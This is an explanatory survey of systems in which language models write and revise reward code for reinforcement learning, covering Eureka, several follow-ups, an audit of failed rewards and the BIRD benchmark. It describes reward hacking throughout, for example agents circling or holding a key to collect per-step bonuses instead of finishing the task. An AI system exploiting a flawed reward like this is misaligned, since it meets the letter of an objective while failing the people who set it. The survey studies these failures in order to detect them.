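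Ma and colleagues call this report "reward reflection". It lists the value of every reward component and the task score at regular points during training, along with their maximum, mean and minimum. The task score alone would show that a reward had failed but not which part was responsible. The prompt also includes instructions for interpreting the numbers and revising the reward. If the success rate stays near 0, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes, the agent has not managed to optimize it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it. If one component is much larger than the others, it should be rescaled.

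### A revision for a robot hand

One revision in the paper concerns a simulated five-fingered hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. After each success it gets a new target, and the task score is the number of successes in a row. The simulator represents an orientation by four numbers, called a unit quaternion. Let d be the sum of the products of the object's four numbers with the target's. If the numbers are identical, d is 1. The selected reward from the first round was

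exp(−20 × |d − 1| / 2).

The report on its training included these values:

| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation reward | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Successes in a row | 0.00 | 0.83 | 8.83 | 9.29 |
| Episode length | 7 | 384 | 434 | 482 |

The rotation reward barely changed after the second checkpoint, so the prompt's advice would have been to rescale, rewrite or remove it. GPT-4 instead described it as mostly adequate, pointed to the varying episode lengths and added a penalty for fast spinning. The new reward was the old one minus

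exp(−10 × (speed − 5))

whenever the object's rotation speed was above 5. The task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

The penalty does not work as GPT-4 described it. It is almost 1 just above the threshold of 5, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5, so an object that spins very fast incurs almost no penalty. The narrow band of high penalties might still discourage the agent from spinning the object faster than 5. The higher score could also be luck, because the search trains each candidate only once and picks the best of 16.

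The original rotation reward also has a flaw, which the revision didn't fix, though the agent still learned the task. Reversing the signs of all four numbers gives another description of the same orientation, so d can be −1 instead of 1 when the object is exactly on target. The reward is then exp(−20), or practically 0.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues published their results in 2023. They ran Eureka with a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and tested it on 29 simulated tasks with ten different robots. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym benchmark and included running, flying a quadcopter and opening a cabinet. The other 20 required two robot hands to work together, such as throwing an object from one hand to the other or pouring from a kettle.

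There were two main baselines. The human baseline was the shaped reward that researchers had written for each benchmark task. The sparse baseline trained the agent directly on the task score. For the two-handed tasks, this score mostly just recorded success or failure.

Task scores have different units, so the paper compares methods on the Isaac Gym tasks by a human-normalized score:

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

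A score of 0 means the new reward worked no better than the task score alone (the sparse baseline), and 1 means it matched the human reward. If the sparse baseline scores 1, the human reward 6 and the new reward 7, the normalized score is 6/5, or 1.2. The measure becomes unstable when the human reward is hardly better than the sparse one, because the denominator is close to 0. One of Eureka's cabinet rewards had a normalized score of 11.98. To limit the effect of such outliers, Ma and colleagues restricted each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging over all 29 tasks.

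By this measure, Eureka's average improvement over the human rewards was 52%. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka also outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

Eureka also did better than an adapted version of Yu and colleagues' method, even though Ma and colleagues built the fixed parts of that baseline mostly from components of the human rewards. The two methods performed about equally well on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but the templates did much worse on complex ones. On the humanoid running task, one template reward that set a target height, speed and direction for the torso got a normalized score of 0.

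Further experiments tested the parts of Eureka separately. Two rounds of 16 candidates gave better results than one round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts. When the report contained only the task score, the average normalized score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex tasks. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered performance, but the rewards still matched or exceeded human-written ones on most Isaac Gym tasks.

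### Who had the advantage

Several choices in the evaluation affect how to interpret these numbers. Most importantly, Eureka was judged by the same task score it had used during its search. It used that score to pick the winner of every round and included it in every report. This is a legitimate way to solve the reward design problem as Singh and colleagues defined it, but the results show how well Eureka can optimize a known score rather than how well GPT-4 understands a request.

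The task score can compensate for a misleading task description. As printed in the paper, the description of one door task gives the goal as closing an open door, but the score counts a success when the two handles are far apart. A reward based only on the description might teach the agent to close the door, but a search that measures the score could discard that reward and keep one that opens the door.

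Selecting among hundreds of candidates also favours those that scored well by luck. Ma and colleagues partly corrected for this by training with the final reward five more times and averaging the results. But their main results use the best of five searches, so a user who runs only one search should expect worse results.

The training settings probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues kept the PPO settings that had been chosen for each task to make the human rewards work well, and Booth and colleagues found that the best reward can depend on such settings.

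For each training run, the reported score was the best of ten checkpoints. Every method was scored this way, but the rule overstates the performance of unstable runs. An agent whose success rate swings between 20% and 80% scores 80%, higher than one that stays at 60%. On the two-handed tasks, learning curves were less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, so the rule may have helped Eureka somewhat.

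### Free-form code without a guarantee

GPT-4 can use any formula in a reward, including ones an expert would be unlikely to try. The cabinet reward with a normalized score of 11.98 has three parts. Two reward the gripper for being close to the handle, and neither can exceed 1. The third is exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer has moved. It is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 at 0.39, the point at which the task counts as solved. Once the drawer is well open, the third part makes up almost all of the reward, so the agent gains little from anything except opening the drawer further.

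This cabinet reward had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward. Most of Eureka's successful rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks correlated only weakly with the human rewards, and a few correlated negatively. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition.

Some of the novelty may be accidental, however. Another reward for the robot hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward and a normalized score of 1.45. Its rotation part is exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d)), and a comment in the code wrongly puts this minimum between 0 and 1. The minimum can be negative, so the rotation part is 1 when d is 1 but 1.65 when d is −1. Both values of d describe an object in the target orientation, so the reward still directs the agent toward that orientation despite the mistake. The same code gives a fingertip a higher distance reward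 for being more than 0.1 from the object than for being near it, though a separate penalty partly offsets this.

Eureka does not require the generated reward to be potential-based, so the policy-invariance theorem does not apply. Suppose GPT-4 writes a reward that gives the DoorKey agent 0.1 for every step it holds the key. At γ = 0.99, an agent that picks up the key and then stands still gets a return of about 10. Reaching the goal gives less than 1 and ends the episode, so the optimal policy is to keep holding the key and never reach the goal.

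Eureka tests a reward by the task score of the agent trained on it, but doesn't prove that the reward is correct. The agent that stands still has a task score of 0, so its reward would lose to any candidate whose agent reaches the goal. The test can only detect problems that affect the task score under the training algorithm and number of steps used. A reward could pass because an agent trained with PPO had not yet found the loophole, and then fail when someone trains the agent for longer. Errors of this kind are common enough that Wang and colleagues, whose DoorKey agent walked in circles, could sort them into types.

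If the agent must also return the key to where it found it, the designer can describe the new task simply by adding a sentence to the description. The designer must also change the task score, or the search will keep favouring rewards for the old task. GPT-4 may only use variables from the environment's code, so it cannot write the new reward correctly if these don't include the key's original square.

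### Pen spinning and human feedback

Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to train a simulated hand to spin a pen between its fingers, a task that no benchmark included. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the researchers trained a policy with that reward. They then trained this policy further, using the same reward and a fixed sequence of target orientations that make up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. Neither the first policy without the further training nor a policy trained on the spin from scratch completed a single cycle.

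The search can also start from a human-written reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. On the tasks Ma and colleagues selected for this test, the result always outperformed both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. For pouring from a kettle, one revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. GPT-4 kept the distances that the human reward measured but changed how it scaled and weighted them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying the relevant variables but less good at combining them into a reward.

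For behaviour that is hard to score, such as running naturally, a person's comments can replace the automatic report. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote one reward per round for a humanoid robot. The robot first moved by squat jumps, then waddled like a duck with its body low, then hopped on one foot. Each time, the person described the problem and asked for upright running. In the fourth round, GPT-4 left out a penalty for a low torso that it had added the round before, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

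Ma and colleagues showed 20 students videos of this robot and of one trained on the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. The students evidently cared about something that the speed-based task score did not measure.

### A robot hand with a sense of touch

Nearly all of Eureka's tests took place in simulation. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar search to write reward code for a real four-fingered hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand had to rotate an object about three axes while holding it off the palm, with the palm facing up or down.

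The environment had more than 70 variables, compared with around ten in Eureka's examples. Language models often mixed up the variables' names or types, so Field and colleagues added a complete list of them to the prompt. Eureka's code had added a fixed bonus for success to whatever reward the model wrote. Such a bonus has little effect if the rest of the reward comes to thousands of points, but far outweighs the rest if it comes to a few hundredths. Field and colleagues instead supplied the success bonus and a penalty for ending early as variables, which the model could scale to match its other terms.

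They compared four versions of the prompt with five language models, generating 2,000 rewards in total. Testing every reward with the full 8 billion simulation steps would have taken too much compute, so they used runs of 150 million steps to choose the best and trained only those in full. With the original Eureka prompt, no model produced a reward that solved the task, and the best policy managed 0.18 rotations per episode. With both changes, every model succeeded, and the best policies made between 5.08 and 5.48 rotations. The best policy trained on an existing human-written reward made 4.92.

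The solve rate (the share of episodes with more than one success) was 84% with GPT-4o but between 10% and 31% with the other models. The scalable bonus and penalty were necessary for all five models, and the list of variables was necessary for all except Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

The simulated policies had access to information that a real hand lacks, such as the object's exact position. Field and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to imitate each one using only touch and the positions and movements of the joints. They tried three of these policies on the real hand, along with one based on the human reward. Averaged over ten household objects and all six combinations of axis and palm direction, the results were:

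| Source of the reward | Rotations per trial | Seconds before the trial ended (maximum 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

DeepSeek-R1's lead came mainly from two of the six combinations. In one of them, it made 1.78 rotations while the human baseline made 0.67, but the human baseline did slightly better in two other combinations. The experiment covered a single task on one type of hand, so the exact ranking of the models means little, but it shows that rewards chosen entirely in simulation can produce policies that work on real hardware.

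In simulation, policies trained on generated rewards rotated objects faster than the human baseline but dropped them sooner. On the real hand, they held objects longer than the baseline did. Field and colleagues suggest that fast movement had made these policies sensitive to small changes in contact, and that real touch sensors give smoother signals, which let the hand correct its grip in time. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

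The generated code was also much shorter. Gemini's best reward used seven variables and 24 lines, while the human-written one used 66 variables and 111 lines. A person could check the shorter one in a few minutes, but the robot-hand examples from Eureka show that even short code can contain errors that are easy to miss.

### Screening rewards before training

Fully training every candidate takes by far the most computation in a search like Eureka's. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by starting with tests that need less of it. The task is to steer a robot through a simulated crowd of up to 20 people in a square 12 metres across. The search works with eight candidate rewards at a time and has three stages.

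The first stage needs no training and uses 100 recorded scenarios, each with ten paths that a robot might take. At each moment, a simple rule ranks the ten paths, putting success above progress and progress above collision. The candidate reward ranks the same paths by how much reward they have collected so far. The candidate's score is the average correlation between the two rankings. Over ten generations, a language model modifies and combines the high-scoring rewards. Each generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

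This test would detect the flaw in the DoorKey reward that gave 0.02 for each step forward. An agent that walks in circles for all 640 steps, turning on every fourth step, collects 9.6 before discounting, while one that reaches the goal in 40 steps collects less than 2. The reward therefore ranks circling above reaching the goal, contrary to the rule. But the test can only detect a loophole if one of the recorded paths exploits it.

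In the second stage, a small policy trains on each candidate for 8,000 steps, and the language model adjusts the code according to the results. This happens 16 times. With eight candidates, the stage takes about a million training steps, a tenth of a single full run. The third stage has three rounds of full training, with 10 million steps per run. If all eight candidates take part, that is 24 full runs, compared with 80 in a standard Eureka search.

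Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting policies in crowds where people could change their destination along the way. All four methods in the table used the same type of policy and differed only in the reward:

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| CrowdNav++ (hand-written) | 89.4% | 7.9% |
| CARD (another language-model method) | 91.4% | 6.1% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% |

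In a test by Zhao and colleagues, Eureka did worse than the hand-written reward, so its advantage on the 2023 benchmarks doesn't carry over to every task. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and started the search from a simplified version of the CrowdNav++ reward.

EvoNav's reward was not better in every respect. With it, the robot spent almost twice as large a share of its time in places where people were about to walk as with the hand-written reward, and almost three times as large a share when people kept to fixed destinations. The first-stage rule covers success, progress and collisions, but not the comfort of people around the robot.

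Most of the improvement came before any full training. The success rate was 90.1% after the first stage, 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third. The third stage reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

The approach depends on tests that use little compute ranking rewards in roughly the same order as full training. As evidence that they do, Zhao and colleagues point out that the distribution of scores is nearly identical in the second and third stages. This is weak evidence on its own, because the candidates could have changed rank without changing the distribution. The steady rise in the success rate is more convincing.

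### Keeping what worked

In Eureka, GPT-4 rewrites the whole reward function each round and can drop a useful part, as it did with the penalty for a low torso. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by storing each component as a separate named module. A reward is a weighted sum of modules, and the weights depend partly on how closely each module's value followed the task score during training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best one so far, the system returns to the previous set. On 17 tasks, MLREF outperformed other language-model methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

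Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, keep whole reward functions instead. Their system, R²E, stores the five best rewards from any round. It also replaces Eureka's single prompt with three prompts, which give the language model different roles:

- The Explorer receives the best reward and another from the stored five, and proposes something structurally different.
- The Guardian receives only the best reward and makes cautious changes, such as rescaling a component that is too large.
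- The Evolver combines parts of the best reward with parts of another stored one and makes small changes.

The first round has no roles. In the second, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates and the other two roles write two each. The Explorer then writes four fewer each round, and in the fifth round the Guardian and the Evolver write eight each. In one task with a robot hand, the Explorer's rewards had an average task score of 4.9, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian's and 17.7 for the Evolver's. The Explorer is still useful if it occasionally produces an idea that the others can improve.

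Chang and colleagues tested R²E on 14 tasks from the same two benchmarks as Eureka. They gave every search method the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and matched the number of candidates. R²E had the highest success rate on all eight two-handed tasks. The scores on the six Isaac Gym tasks were:

| Task | Sparse | Human | Eureka | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
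| Anymal (following a set speed) | −1.962 | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.014 |
| Quadcopter (hovering) | −0.345 | −0.091 | −0.042 | −0.021 |
| AllegroHand (turning an object) | 0.06 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 23.45 |
| FrankaCabinet (opening a cabinet) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand (turning an object) | 0.05 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.96 |
| Average human-normalized score | 0 | 1 | 1.46 | 2.49 |

Eureka's rewards did worse than human-written rewards on ShadowHand, although the original paper had reported that they were at least as good. The two experiments used different language models, and the score varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

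R²E's lead in the average comes mostly from the cabinet task. The human reward scored 0.12 there, so R²E's perfect score normalizes to 8.1 and Eureka's score to 3.1. This task accounts for about four fifths of the difference between Eureka's average of 1.46 and R²E's 2.49. If normalized scores were capped at 3, as in Ma and colleagues' average, the averages would be 1.44 and 1.64. R²E scored higher than Eureka on every task, but its lead was smaller on the others.

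The stored rewards and the changing roles both seem to help. Performance fell when Chang and colleagues let the system build only on the best reward of the previous round, as Eureka does. The success rate for removing the cap from a pen was 73% when the division of labour between the roles was fixed and 90% when it could change. Storing five rewards worked better than storing three, eight, 12 or 16 on all four tasks they tried. They chose this number using some of the tasks from the main comparison, so the reported scores may be slightly too high.

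Part of the performance comes from the size of the search. On the pen task, the success rate was 39% after 16 candidates, 90% after 80 and 95% after 120. Chang and colleagues leave open how to decide when to stop searching. If a single training run decides which rewards are kept, a mediocre reward with one lucky run can stay among the five best for several rounds, and the model will keep building on it.

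## An audit of failed rewards in grid worlds and simple robots

Searches like Eureka's look for rewards that work and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues, whose DoorKey agent learned to walk in circles, studied the failures instead. They classified the mistakes in rewards written by a language model. They then gave the model a list of common mistakes and the results of a short training run, and asked it to repair its code.

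### The tasks and the five conditions

The study covers nine MiniGrid tasks and four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Besides DoorKey, the grid tasks include KeyCorridor and LavaGap. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in another room and then pick up an object behind a locked door, according to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*. In LavaGap, the agent has to pass through a narrow gap in a strip of lava. Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* explains that touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. Two of the robots, Reacher and FetchReach, are arms that must move to a target. The other two, HalfCheetah and Hopper, run forwards.

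Wang and colleagues trained all the agents with PPO, for 3,000 episodes on the grids and 1,000 or 3,000 with the robots. For the grids and the arms, the task score is the share of successes in the last 100 training episodes. The running tasks have no criterion for success, so the score there is the average return. Most results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. There were five conditions:

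- No shaping: the agent receives only the environment's own reward.
- One-shot: Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, writes a reward function once.
- Iterative: the same model writes a function and then revises it up to three times.
- Hand-written: a person writes the reward and tunes the size of the bonuses.
- Novelty bonus: the agent receives an RND bonus for unfamiliar observations, with a fixed weight of 0.1.

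In the one-shot and iterative conditions, every run has its own generated reward function. The function can use the agent's observation and action, the environment's reward and some named facts, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It can also store values in a dictionary that resets after each episode, so it can give a bonus only the first time the agent picks up the key in an episode. If the agent had to return the key, the function could store where the agent was standing when it picked it up, but the agent can't see the dictionary and would have to remember the place itself.

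### How the rewards failed

Reward flooding was one of the two common mistakes and among the most damaging. It occurs when small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One example is the reward of 0.02 per forward step that taught an agent to circle. Another function gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. At γ = 0.99, holding the key for the rest of a 640-step episode earns a discounted return of about 1, roughly as much as reaching the goal. After 500 episodes of training with this function, the agent reached the goal 29% of the time. Neither reward is potential-based, so the policy-invariance theorem does not rule out such loopholes.

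The other common mistake was misusing the environment's interface. Some functions referred to information that the environment does not provide, and others got the action numbers wrong. In the Farama Foundation's DoorKey environment, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent and action 2 moves it forward. A language model might assume that the numbers are directions of travel. A bonus meant for moving in direction 0 would then reward the agent for turning left on the spot.

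These errors depend heavily on the prompt. Field and colleagues listed every variable in their prompt to reduce syntax errors and mismatched variable types. When Wang and colleagues documented the whole interface in a later test, every initial and final function passed an automatic check for such errors. The documentation must also be correct. The official page for KeyCorridor lists the toggle action as unused, although the agent needs it to open the locked door.

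In a few cases the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. This type of failure is harder to identify because an agent may also fail to learn from a reasonable reward. The researchers assigned the types themselves and compared their labels with a language model's. When the model assigned one of the two common types, its label matched theirs in 32 of 34 cases, but its overall accuracy was only 71%.

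### From a diagnosis to a revision

The iterative condition turns these types into feedback for the language model:

1. The model writes a reward function from a description of the task. If the code does not run, the system returns the error message, up to three times.
2. PPO trains an agent on the function for 500 episodes.
3. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the revisions stop.
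4. Otherwise, the system checks the agent's success rate and mean reward against three rules.
5. The model receives its previous code, the two numbers, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a new version.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat up to three times. A new agent then trains on the last version for 3,000 episodes. Not counting retries, the whole process uses at most four calls to the language model and 4,500 training episodes. It needs far fewer training runs than Eureka's 80 candidates require. But the third revision goes to full training without a test, and the system does not return to an earlier version if the last one is worse.

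The rules are simple thresholds:

| Warning | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success rate below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success rate below 10% |
| Learning plateau | Success rate between 10% and 70%, with an improvement of less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes |

The plateau warning can never appear in these experiments, because the test runs last only 500 episodes. The hacking rule easily detects an agent that walks in circles, since such an agent can collect a reward of 9.6 in an episode without reaching the goal. But the rule can also flag a good reward function early in training. Suppose a function gives 0.3 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and the agent earns both rewards in every episode but reaches the goal in only 10% of them. The agent's mean reward is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the model receives a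 warning about reward hacking, although the agent has learned two of the three stages.

The function that gave 0.01 per step for holding the key shows how revisions can raise the success rate. It also gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, and it subtracted 0.02 per step near the end of an episode. In the first revision, the model removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for getting further to the right than before, which raised the success rate from 29% to 67%. In the second, it increased the one-time bonuses to 0.5 and added more exploration rewards, and the success rate rose to 78%. In the third, it removed the exploration rewards and added a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

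Under the published thresholds, none of the three warnings should have appeared in this example, because the success rate was never below 20%. The model apparently made these changes using only its own code, the two numbers and the fixed list of mistakes.

### Results on grids and robot arms

Revised rewards were far better than one-shot rewards in DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, but not everywhere:

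| Success rate | No shaping | One-shot | Iterative | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
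| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

In the two remaining grid tasks, no method succeeded even 1% of the time.

One-shot rewards in DoorKey 8×8 led to an average success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation across the ten runs of 47.3 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average. Most runs must therefore have succeeded almost always or almost never, so a user who asks for a single reward has roughly even odds of getting one that works.

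Shaping did not help in LavaGap or FourRooms, where agents did best with the environment's own reward. In FourRooms, the agent only has to find a goal, so there is no intermediate step to reward. In LavaGap, a bonus for moving towards the goal also draws the agent towards the lava. This may partly explain why shaping did worse there, but the researchers did not test it.

The novelty bonus did not improve on the plain reward in any grid task. This is weak evidence about RND in general, because the bonus's weight of 0.1 was too high for at least one task. With a weight of 0.01, agents solved the 5×5 DoorKey grid every time. None of the three weights that Wang and colleagues tried worked on the 8×8 grid.

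### Which part of the feedback helped

Revision takes extra training, so Wang and colleagues first checked whether training time explained the results. They gave the other agents 4,500 episodes as well. In DoorKey 8×8, agents without shaping then reached 4.7%, and those with one-shot rewards reached 57.9%, almost the same as before. In KeyCorridor, however, the extra training raised the score for one-shot rewards from 31.2% to 54.8%.

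They then varied what the language model received between attempts:

| Feedback | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and mean reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus the list and any warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

In KeyCorridor, a second and third attempt helped little when the model was told only that its results were poor. Most of the improvement there came from the fixed list of warnings against per-step bonuses, wrong action numbers and bonuses that are too small. The list contains nothing specific to the run, so a designer could include it in the first prompt.

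The evidence that the warnings add anything is weak. In DoorKey 8×8, one of the ten runs succeeded 1% of the time without warnings and 100% of the time with them. That run accounts for 9.9 points of the 10-point difference in mean success rate. In KeyCorridor, the difference was 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 47.

Wang and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time, with three runs per setting. Without the hacking rule, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% and hardly changed in DoorKey 8×8. They took this as a sign that false alarms had led the model to damage useful rewards. Without the rule for weak shaping, success in DoorKey fell from 93% to 64%, while KeyCorridor again rose to 100%.

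The hacking rule could plausibly raise false alarms, given how it works, but these experiments are too noisy to establish that it does. Removing the plateau rule lowered success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, even though that rule could never produce a warning. That 53-point drop must be due entirely to chance, so a 29-point rise could be too.

The main result for KeyCorridor has the same problem. In five smaller experiments with standard settings, each with three to five runs, the iterative method averaged success rates of 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. The 86.7% from the main experiment is therefore probably an overestimate. In one of the smaller experiments, success rose from 55% to 87% when the researchers removed the text descriptions of events, such as "opened door", that the reward function could use. The model had written overly specific rules around these descriptions, but the difference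 may again be partly due to chance.

### False alarms on running robots

For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the system falsely warned of reward hacking in every round, whatever the reward function contained. The environment never reports a success for these robots, so the success rate is always 0, while HalfCheetah's mean reward is around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5. The language model responded to the warnings by removing parts of the reward function that had been helping.

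Wang and colleagues replaced the success rules with a comparison between the two halves of the test run. If the average return in the second half is less than 0.9 times that in the first, the model is told that returns are declining. If the two differ by less than 5%, the warning is that returns have stagnated. The false alarms about hacking stopped, but scores barely improved:

| Average return | No shaping | One-shot | Iterative, success rules | Iterative, return rules |
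|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,040 | 2,215 |
| Hopper | 453 | 485 | 525 | 472 |

None of the differences the researchers tested here was statistically significant. With Hopper, the reward was probably not the main obstacle. The default reward produced a return of 882 when agents trained for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000. Revision with the success rules used 1,600 episodes in total, including 600 for test runs, and reached only 525.

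Unlike DoorKey, these environments already have a dense reward that gives the agent useful information at every step, so replacing it with one written by a language model leaves less room for improvement. Under the new rules, the system will also report stagnation even when an agent has already learned to run well, because its return will be steady.

### Variation between rewards and between training runs

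Two runs can differ because the language model wrote different rewards or because training itself is random. The total variance in the task score is the sum of two parts:

Var(score) = variance of the average score between rewards + average variance between training runs on the same reward.

If three rewards always lead to success and two never do, the second part is 0 and all the variance comes from the rewards. If every reward succeeds in half of its training runs, the first part is 0.

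To estimate the parts, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds, or 25 runs per task. They divided the variance into the effect of the reward, the effect of the seed and a remainder:

| Task | Reward | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
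| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The seed column captures only seeds that help or hurt with all five rewards. A seed that helps with one reward and hurts with another adds to the remainder, which probably contains much of the randomness in training. With only five rewards, the estimates of the reward's share are also imprecise. The 95% interval is 66% to 100% in DoorKey, 0% to 90% in KeyCorridor and 0% to 63% with Hopper.

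Even so, if an agent fails in DoorKey, training it again on the same reward is almost certainly a waste of time, and the designer should get a new reward. In Hopper, one training run is probably weak evidence of whether a reward is good. That is a concern for searches like Eureka's, which work on robots and train an agent on each candidate reward only once, though Eureka's training runs are much longer and may be more consistent.

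Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also found that results vary widely. In their system, LEARN-Opt, language models write both the rewards and the performance measures from only a description of the task. The average candidate reward failed, and it took several runs to find good ones.

### Revision from the same starting reward

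The main comparison between one-shot and revised rewards was not quite fair, because only the revision prompt contained the list of common mistakes. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave both conditions the same prompt, with a complete description of the interface and advice on avoiding the known mistakes. Each pair of runs also started from the same reward function and used the same random seed. They tested Haiku and two stronger models, with ten pairs for each combination of model and task:

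| Model | Task | One-shot | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Haiku's one-shot rewards scored about 21 points higher on both tasks than with the basic prompt. Revision improved the average in five of the six rows, but none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

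Revision may still have an effect. For Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, it improved four of the ten pairs and left the other six unchanged. If revision made no difference, each of the four changes would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way with probability 2/16, or 0.125. This is the smallest of the six p-values, so the correction multiplies it by six, which gives 0.75. With only four changed pairs, the result could not have passed the test, however large the improvements were. When one-shot rewards already work most of the time, showing a benefit from revision takes many more than ten pairs.

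A designer also has alternatives to revision that use about the same resources. One is to have the model write three separate rewards, train an agent on each for 500 episodes, and keep the best. In the main experiment, this method scored 5.3 points lower than revision in DoorKey 8×8 and 26.6 points lower in KeyCorridor, and the two methods scored the same in UnlockPickup. With ten runs per method, the first two differences could be due to chance.

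The other alternative is a very small version of Eureka's search. Haiku writes two rewards, the system tests both, and Haiku writes two revisions of the better one without any warnings in its input. The system tests the revisions and trains an agent on the best of the four rewards. With the same number of model calls and training episodes as the diagnostic method, this search reached 98.4% in DoorKey 8×8 and 61.7% in KeyCorridor, while the diagnostic method reached 94.6% and 46.5%. These differences are not significant either, but they give no reason to prefer diagnosis to a small search.

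For a task like DoorKey, the cheapest improvement is therefore a better first prompt, with a full description of the interface and a warning about per-step bonuses. Relying on a single reward is still risky, since Haiku's one-shot rewards failed about a fifth of the time. Briefly testing a few candidates, or revising one that does badly, is worth the cost, since all the language-model calls in the three-model test cost only an estimated $9.49. But these methods all need a success signal from the environment, and none of them can be used to check whether a running robot moves the way it should.

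## BIRD, a comparison of reward-design methods under equal conditions

After Eureka, many groups built systems in which a language model writes and revises reward code, and most reported better results than Eureka's. These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the groups used different language models, simulators and training algorithms, trained different numbers of policies, and gave the models different kinds of feedback.

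The choice of language model alone can change how well a reward-design method scores. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, ran Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks with two models. Its average human-normalized score was 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o. Their own system, RF-Agent, scored 1.70 and 2.68 with the same models. RF-Agent scored higher than Eureka with either model, but Eureka with GPT-4o scored higher than RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini.

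Researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic published *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* in October 2026. The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs reward-design methods under the same conditions. It calls a method supervised if the method uses the benchmark's score during the search, as Eureka does, and unsupervised if it has no access to that score.

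### Populations, stored trajectories and search trees

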